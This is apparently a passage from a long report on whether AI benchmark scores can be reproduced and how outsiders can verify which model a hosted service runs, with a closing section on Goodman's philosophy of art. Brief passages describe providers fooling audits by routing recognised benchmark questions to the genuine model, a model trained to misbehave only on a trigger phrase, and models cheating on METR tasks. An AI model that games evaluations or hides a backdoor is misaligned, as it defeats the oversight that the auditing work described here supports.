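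Differences between training runs matter little to someone who only wants to know roughly how capable a model is, if the score is an average over many tests or comes from a test with a known small spread. They do matter for bias scores and for lists of prompts that a model refuses. In the study of artificial data, three ordinary models with three billion weights averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tests. By the formula above, a fourth should score between about 53.0% and 55.5%, which is close enough for a buyer comparing products. Averaging helps because ups and downs on individual tests partly cancel. *Physics of Language Models* found that scores on one common test, HellaSwag, were fairly stable across eight seeds, while scores on others varied greatly.

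The models in all these studies are small because training large models repeatedly is expensive. *ReScraper*'s developers, for instance, varied the seed only at their smallest model size. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights and Chang and colleagues at one billion. The largest models in these studies had three billion weights and were trained with only three seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a seven-billion-weight model, but those checkpoints are not public. Larger models may be more repeatable, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that they ended up more alike. But the only two runs that went wrong in *PolyPythias* were of the largest model. How far two training runs of a commercial chatbot would differ is unknown.

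## What model cards and published test settings leave open

E has only the model card. A card might still be enough to identify the model the publisher tested, and for someone with access to learn how to repeat the test.

### From two pages to a system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a model card of one or two pages with each model, covering what it is for, what it is not for, and how well it works for different groups of people. The proposal came after researchers had found that commercial image-recognition systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The paper's examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

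The model card template from Mitchell and colleagues has a line for the model's version, partly so that users can match a known bug to the right version, but it otherwise leaves developers a lot of freedom. Companies may keep their training techniques secret, and details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". That is reasonable for the template's intended purpose, since a hospital can decide whether a model suits its patients without being able to tell it apart from every other model.

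Companies now write much longer cards for their largest models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the safeguards that separate the two products, gives the number of trials behind a benchmark score, states which configuration it tested, and reports an audit of the model's behaviour. Most cards contain far less. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, with a median length of 238 words. *MetaGAI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for automatically written cards, cites a 2024 analysis that found the evaluation section was often missing or incomplete.

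### Why two models can fit one card

A model card fits every model that matches its description. Suppose the publisher's card gives the architecture, the number of weights, the training data, the intended use and the score of 72%. C's retrained model has the same architecture, size and training data, and may well score 72% too, within the margin of error. The card then fits both models, although their weights differ.

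Two of Chang and colleagues' models with different pretraining seeds could be most vulnerable to different jailbreaks, even if the same model card accurately described the architecture, data and rough rate of failed refusals of both.

Fewer models fit a model card that reports more results. If the publisher adds a bias score and a list of prompts that the model refused, most of C's retrained models will probably no longer fit. But no list of results can rule out every other model, for the same reason that B could not confirm a match by asking 198 questions.

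The publisher could also usefully print a hash of the weights in the card, since only one weights file would match it. But E doesn't have the file, so it can't check the hash. Or the publisher could identify the model by its history, as "the model that Anthropic released in September 2026 as Claude Fable 5.1". That phrase picks out one release whatever else the card contains, but it is only as precise as the name, which can cover several configurations.

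Different models may have cards that are almost the same apart from the title. Laufer and colleagues found that as developers fine-tune one model from another, the cards tend to get shorter and more of their text comes from templates or automatic tools.

### How often the settings are missing

Even if the card doesn't identify the exact model, E could use it to tell B how to run the test, as long as the publisher listed the settings. Publishers rarely list them all, according to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The paper groups 101,955 published results for 5,816 models into 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a way of scoring. It reports that 96.5% of the combinations, not of the results, lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

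Reuel and colleagues required few details. For an ordinary test, they looked only for the temperature, which was missing from 93.9% of the combinations, and the maximum answer length, which was missing from 95.6%. For tests of agents, they also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and found neither in any record. They did not require the seed or the hardware, so even a record that passed might not be enough to repeat the test exactly.

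The figure may nevertheless exaggerate how much publishers leave out, because it describes records in a shared database called Every Eval Ever, and some of those records come from leaderboards. If a developer gave the temperature in an appendix and nobody copied it into the database, the record would count as incomplete. The paper *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gaps depend heavily on the source. Its records come in 31 formats. The share of records listing the platform used to run the model averages 27% when every format counts equally, but it is only 2% across all records. So most records must come from a few formats that omit the platform.

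Developers documented the settings behind their test results less fully than outside parties did. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of a model and a test. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

Missing settings make it hard to explain why two parties disagree. Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations scored the same model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Chance probably explains some of these differences, since the 5% threshold doesn't depend on how many questions a test has. But GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%, which is too wide a gap to be due to chance.

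Some reported scores may disagree because different models were tested. Reuel and colleagues mention that Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the comparison doesn't specify a size, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

### Prompts, harnesses and scaffolds

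Evaluators who ask the same questions often word the instructions differently. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts and three default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). These choices made no clear difference to gpt-oss's scores, but older models could be more sensitive. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on the knowledge test MMLU with one program and 48.8% with another.

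The name of the harness doesn't always determine which questions a model is given. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public evaluation framework, and compared the results with the official records question by question. On one test there were no shared questions to compare, because the data-processing software now put the rows in another order and the same selection procedure picked different examples. On another test, the official record for a Pythia model contained only empty answers, each with a score of zero, while the re-run produced real answers, a few of them correct.

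For agents, the scaffold usually matters much more than the wording of the prompt. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix 500 faults in real software. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, presumably in percentage points. A published score may also cover only part of the test. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

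ARC Prize found a larger gap in September 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to the model at each step. ARC Prize calls both programs harnesses, although managing context is usually the scaffold's job. It uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models, which is fair because they all run in the same standard harness. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher score. If a card gave either score without naming the harness, E's estimate of Astra's score in the other set-up could be off by 37 points.

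### The agent's computer and the date

An agent works inside a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports how scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed when the company varied these resources but kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The benchmark recommends how much of each resource to provide for each task. The strictest set-up shut down any container that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, while the most generous had no limit. The score was six points higher without the limit (p < 0.01).

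Part of the reason is that fewer containers crashed. With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents had begun to solve tasks in ways that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models first install a large set of standard tools, which uses up the memory under a tight limit, while others write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less.

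Changing the resources can therefore favour one model over another. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead under three points on an agent benchmark until they know the set-ups matched. The effect depends on the test, though. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

The date can change a score too, even when no question depends on it. Many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt, where users may not see it. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024 and kept everything else fixed. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice tests and up to 14 points on GSM8K. No date was good for all models or all tests.

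These gaps compare the two most extreme of 366 days, so they are a poor guide to the difference between two ordinary days. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score, or about half a percentage point for a model that scores 70%. Small tests also widen the gaps. Eight of the nine published gaps on GSM8K are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used about 132 of its 1,319 problems. Each problem would then be worth about three quarters of a percentage point.

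Their week-long test of a hosted model is more relevant to D. They sent the same multiple-choice questions to a dated snapshot of GPT-5.1 on seven days in December 2025, with an empty system prompt and a temperature of zero. Each day they ran every test twice and got the same score both times. Between days, the GPQA score varied by up to 4%, or about eight questions. They attribute this to the date that OpenAI inserts. The identical scores within each day support this explanation, although another overnight change at OpenAI could have had the same effect. They recommend removing the date or, if that isn't possible, keeping it constant and reporting it. D can't do either with a hosted model, but can spread the runs over several days and record when they took place.

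### How the evaluator counts

Two evaluators can publish different scores for identical answers. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI accepts an answer only in the form "Answer: A". Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% under this rule, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored this low because it often did not follow the format, so the score is a poor measure of how much science it knows.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is another example. An evaluator adds up the model's prediction errors, divides the total L by the length of the text N, and reports e^(L/N). One common program counts N in tokens and another counts it in words. With the same total error, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 for Llama-2-7B using tokens and 8.79 using words. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model had got much worse.

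How cheating is scored can matter even more. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are very rough. Even so, E would learn almost nothing from a card that gave one of the three figures without the scoring rule.

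Some tests use a second language model to mark the answers or to play a customer who talks to the agent. Epoch AI warns that the choice of second model can have a sizeable effect. To repeat such a test, B has to identify both models, and the second may be hosted by a provider that can replace or retire it.

### Where developers' scores hold up

Independent test results on GPQA-Diamond are mostly consistent with developers' published scores, despite the many ways to get a different score. Epoch AI chose one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own.

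| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Seven of the published scores come from the models' developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

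This is good evidence that these developers did not inflate their scores by much, but with only 198 questions, the test could not have detected a small exaggeration. The standard errors are two to three points, so a published score would have to be off by about four to six points for the difference to be significant. Six of the seven developers' own scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of exaggeration.

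GPQA-Diamond is also easy to repeat because it needs no scaffold or container and each question has only four options. The agreement therefore doesn't show that developers' scores on agent benchmarks could be reproduced as closely.

Even on this test, there has been one large gap. Anthropic published a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes the settings differed, but says it is hard to find the exact cause of such gaps because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

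### What a stranger would need to know

The list below is close to the minimum that someone outside the original team needs to repeat a result. Each item made a large difference in at least one of the cases described above.

| What to publish | What a difference has done |
|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier or hash of the weights | The two models called o3 scored 75.7% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, partly because of different computing budgets |
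| Inference engine and its settings, or the provider | One model's GSM8K score fell by 16.6 points |
| Full prompt, including the system prompt and date | GSM8K scores differed by up to 14 points between the best and worst dates |
| Temperature, reasoning setting and answer limit | The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning and 53% at medium |
| Harness, its version and the exact questions | LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% or 48.8% on MMLU |
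| Scaffold and tools, for agents | SWE-bench Verified scores changed by up to 15% |
| Memory, processor and time limits, for agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores changed by 6 points |
| Scoring rule, including failed runs and cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 |

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the database, asks developers for a similar list that also includes the number of attempts but omits the container's resources and the date.

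Publishing the full log of a run would cover several rows, because B could read the exact questions, prompts and answers. Epoch AI does this for many of its own tests. It keeps bots out of the logs so that the questions are less likely to enter training data, and for FrontierMath it shows only the ten public problems. A log can record when each request was sent and which model name the evaluator used, even though it can't show a date or an instruction that the provider adds without showing the evaluator.

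## How an outsider can check which model answered

D can't tell which weights are answering six months later, even with a complete log of the publisher's run. D has no file to hash, and system_fingerprint, the one label that OpenAI returned with each answer, changed too often to help. D can still try to recognise the model by its behaviour, or ask the provider to prove what it is running.

### Sameness of behaviour as a rule

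Two systems behave the same if, for every prompt, they give each possible answer with the same probability. That is, P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y, where P gives the probabilities for one system and Q those for the other. This is an equivalence relation. By this definition, a network and its copy with reordered neurons are the same, apart from rounding. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are different, despite their shared weights, because their safeguards change some of the answers. Both results suit someone who wants to repeat a score.

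An outsider has to compare samples of answers, because there are too many possible answers to check them all. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a single prompt has more than 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token answers.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to do this for models with published weights. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a local copy of the weights, and collects several answers from each. If the two are the same model, an answer from the service should resemble the local answers as much as these resemble each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails:

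MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the local copy, z and z′ are two from the service, and E is the average over all such pairs for one prompt. The auditor then averages the results over prompts. The kernel k scores how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues mainly used one that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose the local copy answers a prompt with "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half. Two of its answers match in both word positions or in neither, so on average they match in one. The table compares three services with the local copy.

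| The service answers | Average match within the service | Average match between the two | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red car" every time | 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 |
| "red car" or "blue bus", equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| "red bus" or "blue car", equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

The last service never gives an answer that the local copy gives, but its MMD is still zero because the kernel compares one position at a time, and in each position both systems use the same words equally often. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Other kernels avoid it but need many more samples. For example, one counts only exact matches, which are rare between long answers.

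With a limited number of answers, the estimated MMD is rarely zero even when the models are the same. To find out how large it gets by chance, the auditor can repeatedly mix all the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the MMD. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the weights.

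A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured the test's power using 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantized or watermarked copies (watermarking alters a model so that its text carries a hidden statistical mark). Power was much lower when the only difference was between 16-bit and 32-bit weights. The test detected every swap between entirely different models except some within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B about three times in four.

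In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one provider), covering four Llama models and nine companies. An endpoint passed if its answers fitted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost at most a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang had co-founded Together.ai, whose endpoints all passed.

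D can't tell from a failed test how far the score has moved. On a programming benchmark, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### Honest hosts differ too

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, raised two objections. The first is that the test misses too many substitutions. On smaller models, its power (the chance of detecting a substitution) stayed below 0.2, even when every answer came from an 8-bit copy. On larger models, a provider could avoid detection by mixing answers from the original and the substitute. When only 20% came from the substitute, the test flagged the provider no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

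Cai and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Gao and colleagues, who reported good power to detect 8-bit copies. A later paper, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), partly supports Cai and colleagues. None of the three tests it tried reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral models, but it used 100 requests per test, while Gao and colleagues used 250.

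The second objection is that honest hosts can fail the test. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own machines, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly for either of the two models they tried. They also point to large MMD values for a reputable provider, and conclude that nobody can fully trust the test. Whether it can be trusted depends on what the auditor wants to know. If a host applies a repetition penalty, its answers follow a different distribution, which may worsen D's score. The test correctly detects that difference, and misleads only an auditor who takes a failure as evidence of swapped weights.

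However, some differences that a test detects don't matter in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model. This shifted every character one place earlier, and the MMD test flagged a difference in every trial. With the space restored, it flagged a difference in 21% of trials.

Their own test avoids this problem by comparing answers through the eyes of the reference model. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. The local copy then scores all of them by log-rank: it ranks the possible tokens at each step from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens actually used. The auditor notes where the service's score falls among the 100 local ones, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the models are the same, these fractions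 should be spread evenly. For n prompts, with the fractions r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎ in ascending order, this statistic measures the unevenness:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

With four prompts, fractions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give a statistic of 0.02, the lowest possible value. If all four fractions are 0.9, because each of the service's answers would be unusual coming from the local copy, the statistic rises to 0.97.

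This rank-based test detected most 4-bit copies better than the MMD test did. It also needs only one request per prompt, and the prompts can look like ordinary conversation, which makes the audit harder for a dishonest provider to spot. Audits that use well-known benchmarks run a real risk of being spotted. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions, sends those to the genuine model and uses a cheaper one for all other requests. If the publisher's 198 questions are public, D could get 72% from such a provider and learn nothing about what its other customers receive. Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

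*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for honest variation between hosts. It compares each host's answers with 16 to 19 legitimate ways of serving the model, rather than a single reference, and counts the host as suspicious only if its answers fit none of them. These versions use different temperatures, penalties and system prompts. When the researchers recalibrated the MMD and rank-based tests to this more lenient standard, both tests had zero power with 200 requests to detect a provider that swapped 10% of its answers.

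Their replacement test relies on a setting such as temperature shifting all the answers together, while a substitute model contributes individual odd ones. The auditor measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model and compares this with the value expected for that model's own answers. The auditor then finds the single temperature at which the average difference is zero, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too unlikely. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of answers swapped, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons.

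The worst of the other three shows that such figures can depend heavily on who hosts the model. The researchers substituted Qwen3.6-27B for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, with long answers and the host's default settings. They detected the swap 69% of the time when one host served the older model, and never when the developer's own platform served it.

The lenient standard is also more useful to a customer who suspects fraud than to D. *API-TAIL* treats repetition penalties of 1.05 and 1.10 as legitimate because real providers use them. A host that applies Ollama's default penalty of 1.1 could therefore pass this audit and still give D a score far from the publisher's.

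Other recent methods use traits that a host's settings affect less. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model selects, since system prompts change its wording more than its tool selection. In its developers' tests, it distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints, but that figure does not measure false alarms. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that each model favours certain answers when asked for a random number. An auditor can collect these answers using one token per request. *KBF* (2026) uses the boundary of a model's knowledge, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to identify the substitute model and estimate how often it answers. A method that ignores more host settings can recognise weights better but reveals less about the rest of the served configuration.

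If the publisher tested a closed model, D has no local copy to use as the reference. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same service instead. The publisher could collect ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the day of the test and keep them for anyone who later wants to check. Comparing them with July's answers would show whether the behaviour had changed, but not why. Keeping the prompts private until that check would be wise, because Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could tune an update to give the old answers to the prompts it expects a checker to use.

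### A developer that checks its hosts

Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, publishes reference results for other hosts to match. It began after noticing that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that users had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The first version of its test program covered tool use. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the program sends a fixed set of conversations to the host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model called a tool at the same points and what it sent to the tool.

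A host can fail this check even when it serves the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on the vLLM inference engine. It recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates from after a particular correction.

Moonshot released a broader version of the verifier together with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings. The new verifier therefore checks that the host enforces the required settings before it tests image reading, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers. The mathematics test is meant to catch faults that don't show up in short answers, such as damage from quantization. One full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

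The verifier is very useful to B, who may have to rent a machine to run a large open model, because it can distinguish a badly configured host from a weak model, which a low score alone can't do. It is less useful for checking identity, because another strong model might well match Moonshot's 98.4% on the mathematics test. Moonshot's own service supplies the reference and also competes with the hosts, which is a reason for outsiders to run the verifier. They can do so because most of it is open source.

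### Tracing an anonymous model

Sometimes an outsider has no claimed model to compare with. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no developer's name attached. Users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its identity, without success. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) instead investigated its identity using properties of the service that the model doesn't control.

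Xi first compared Ox Alpha's advertised limits on input and output length with those of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, which left six candidates. Xi then compared token counts. A service reports how many tokens it received, including any hidden system prompt. If two services use the same tokenizer, their counts for the same text should always differ by the same amount, which is the difference in length between their hidden prompts. Ox Alpha's count was exactly 75 tokens higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, for short questions and for long passages in Chinese and English. Three unrelated models also showed a nearly constant difference on short questions, but Xi ruled them out because the difference varied on a larger set of texts, ranging from 69 to 77 tokens for one of them.

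By 23 August, Xi's records pointed to the GLM-5.3 line. Three days later, Zhipu announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had the family and version right but had not predicted the Flash variant, which shares its siblings' tokenizer but has a different architecture. GLM-5.2 also showed the same constant difference. Sharing a tokenizer is an equivalence relation, but it groups whole families together, and Xi accepts that the method can't detect quantization or normally identify an exact checkpoint. Xi kept dated logs, but the evidence for the prediction would be stronger if Xi had also deposited a sealed prediction with someone else.

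Xi also cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. In that audit, 45.83% of fingerprint checks failed. This is probably not the share of services that had swapped the model, because an honest host's settings can easily change its answers.

### What passing a test proves

D cannot conclude from a passed test that the model is the same. Even in favourable conditions, the test missed nearly a quarter of typical alterations, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed in summer 2024 may have been altered.

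Finding no significant difference between two scores also doesn't prove that they came from the same model. When each run uses 198 fresh questions, only gaps above about nine points are significant, so a test would find no significant difference between models with true scores of 72% and 68% about 86% of the time. A smaller test would miss even more differences, so if such a result counted as proof, using fewer questions would make it easier to "prove" that two models are the same.

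An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. D first chooses a tolerance, say two points, and assumes that the true scores differ by at least that much. D may give up this assumption only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%. With 198 questions per run, the interval extends about 7.4 points either way, so D could not show equivalence even if both runs scored exactly 72%. The number of questions needed per run is

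n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of right answers and d is the tolerance. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk, and the 1.282 gives D an 80% chance of success if the true scores are equal. For p = 0.72 and d = 0.02, n is about 8,600.

Reusing the publisher's questions greatly reduces the number of answers needed. Suppose both parties' models are like the one in the first example, which is certain about most questions and has an even chance on 24% of them. Each model then needs about 2,600 answers, or 13 runs through the same 198 questions, for D to be able to say that the two are equivalent on this test, within two points.

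An equivalence test can also miss rare differences. Suppose a service behaves differently on one request in a thousand. A random sample of 200 requests would contain no such request 82% of the time, and then no statistical method could find the difference. This hardly matters for a science score, but it might for a safety claim, especially if somebody has trained the model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase.

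### Why a tolerance is not an identity

Exact sameness of behaviour is transitive, but no finite number of samples can establish it. D can establish sameness within a tolerance, but that isn't transitive, as with the three models that scored 72, 74.5 and 77. Larger samples don't fix this, because it happens even when the true scores are known.

Sorting models into bands, for example by rounding every score to the nearest five points, would restore transitivity. But it wouldn't help anyone choose a model, because models with 72.4% and 72.6% would fall in different bands, while models with 72.6% and 77.4% would fall in the same one.

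Dropping the claim of identity from D can avoid the problem. "Within two points of the model that the publisher tested in January" compares a version with one fixed reference, so the relation doesn't need to be transitive. That comparison is enough for a buyer who wants to know whether the published 72% is still a fair guide, but testers have to compare each later version with January's answers rather than with the previous version's.

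### Signed hardware reports and cryptographic proofs

Behavioural tests need no help from the provider. Ristea and Mavroudis see them as a complement to attestation, in which the provider supplies evidence of what it is running.

One form uses a trusted execution environment, a closed-off part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't secretly read or change. The chip hashes the software as it starts, and that software can hash the weights as it loads them. D sends a random number, and the chip uses a private key built in by the manufacturer to sign a report containing the hashes and this number. D checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those the publisher printed next to the 72%. The random number shows that the report is new. The report also has to include the key that encrypts D's connection, or the provider could show D a report from one machine and send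 answers from another.

The provider can keep the weights secret because D sees only their hash, so this method, unlike the rank-based test, works for closed models. It also detects a change that affects only one request in a thousand, if the report covers the part that changed. It would not detect a router or safety filter on another machine.

As Cai and colleagues point out, D now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty. D must also know what the hashed software does, so in practice its code should be public. The protection seems to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 GPU with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, the protected GPU produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 79 milliseconds instead of 68 to produce the first token. With one request at a time, it produced 15% fewer tokens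 per second. They did not test a model spread over several GPUs, as the largest models are. The bigger obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer such reports.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights, applied to D's input, produce that answer. D can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and a provider that had used other weights could not feasibly have produced the proof. D still has to trust the publisher's claim that the commitment belongs to the model it tested.

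However, the proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 198 predictions one after another would take more than five and a half days, and a language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes. Newer systems may be much faster, but Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial in 2025.

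## What the philosophy of art says about works and their instances

D's checks test for sameness in behaviour, weights or scores, and the choice between them depends partly on what sort of thing a model is. If a model is a type, as a symphony is, the philosophy of art may help, because philosophers have long argued over what makes something an instance of a particular symphony, novel or print. They mainly disagree about whether an exact match is enough or the instance must also have the right history.

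### Spelling and history

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman called a work *autographic* if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine", and *allographic* otherwise. D'Cruz and Magnus's *Are digital images allographic?* (2014) defends this distinction and gives the example of a student who paints an exact copy of Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks* and writes out a poem by Ezra Pound. The painting isn't a Hopper, and offering it as one would be forgery, but the handwritten page is a genuine copy of Pound's poem.

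Etching is autographic, even though one Rembrandt etching can have many original prints, because each of them must come from Rembrandt's own plate. Goodman later explained that a work is allographic if its identity does not depend on how, when or by whom an instance was produced. A poem is allographic because a copy only has to be spelled correctly, including the punctuation and line breaks.

By this test, a set of weights is allographic. If every number in B's file matches the publisher's, B has the publisher's model, whoever made the copy. B can also delete a spare copy without losing the model, whereas destroying the canvas of *Nighthawks* would destroy the work.

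Goodman thought that an allographic art needs a notation, a way of writing down exactly which features an instance must have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) sets out his requirements. Each written mark must belong to only one character, and it must be possible in principle to tell which. A weights file meets both requirements because every bit is either 0 or 1. Each character must also stand for one class of things, the classes must not overlap, and it must be possible to tell from a thing which character stands for it. The notes in a musical score come close to meeting all of these requirements. They determine which performances are correct, and a good enough listener could write them down from any correct performance.

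Weights fail the second group of requirements. If a weight file stands for the function it computes, a network and a copy with its neurons reordered stand for the same function, so the function alone doesn't determine which file produced it. English fails too, because "man" and "doctor" apply to some of the same people. Goodman therefore identified a novel with its text, but a symphony with the class of performances that comply with its score. On this account, a model is more like a novel than a symphony. It is the text of its weights, and its answers are what people get by using it.

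This supports the view that the weights are the model, but it also makes the copy with reordered neurons a different model, which seems too strict. For digital images, D'Cruz and Magnus take the colour values of the pixels, rather than the bits of the file, as the characters, so two file formats can encode the same image. One could similarly count all orderings of the same neurons as the same spelling.

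### One wrong note

Goodman held that even "the most miserable performance without actual mistakes" counts as a performance of the work, while a brilliant one with a single wrong note does not. If one wrong note made no difference, he argued, a performance of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with one wrong note would still be a performance of the Fifth, and so would another that differed from it by one more note. By adding, dropping and changing one note at a time, an orchestra could then get from the Fifth to "Three Blind Mice" without ever ceasing to perform the Fifth. A rule that treats two models as the same when they are close enough fails in the same way, because a series of small changes can turn one model into a very different one.

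Goodman was happy for people to keep saying that a pianist who misses a note has played a Chopin polonaise, just as they may call a whale a fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by Ridley, who asks what a brilliant performance with one wrong note is a performance *of*, if not the work. Goodman's defenders can answer that the performance refers to the Fifth without being an instance of it. That seems a weak answer, since most listeners would say they had heard the Fifth, not an allusion to it.

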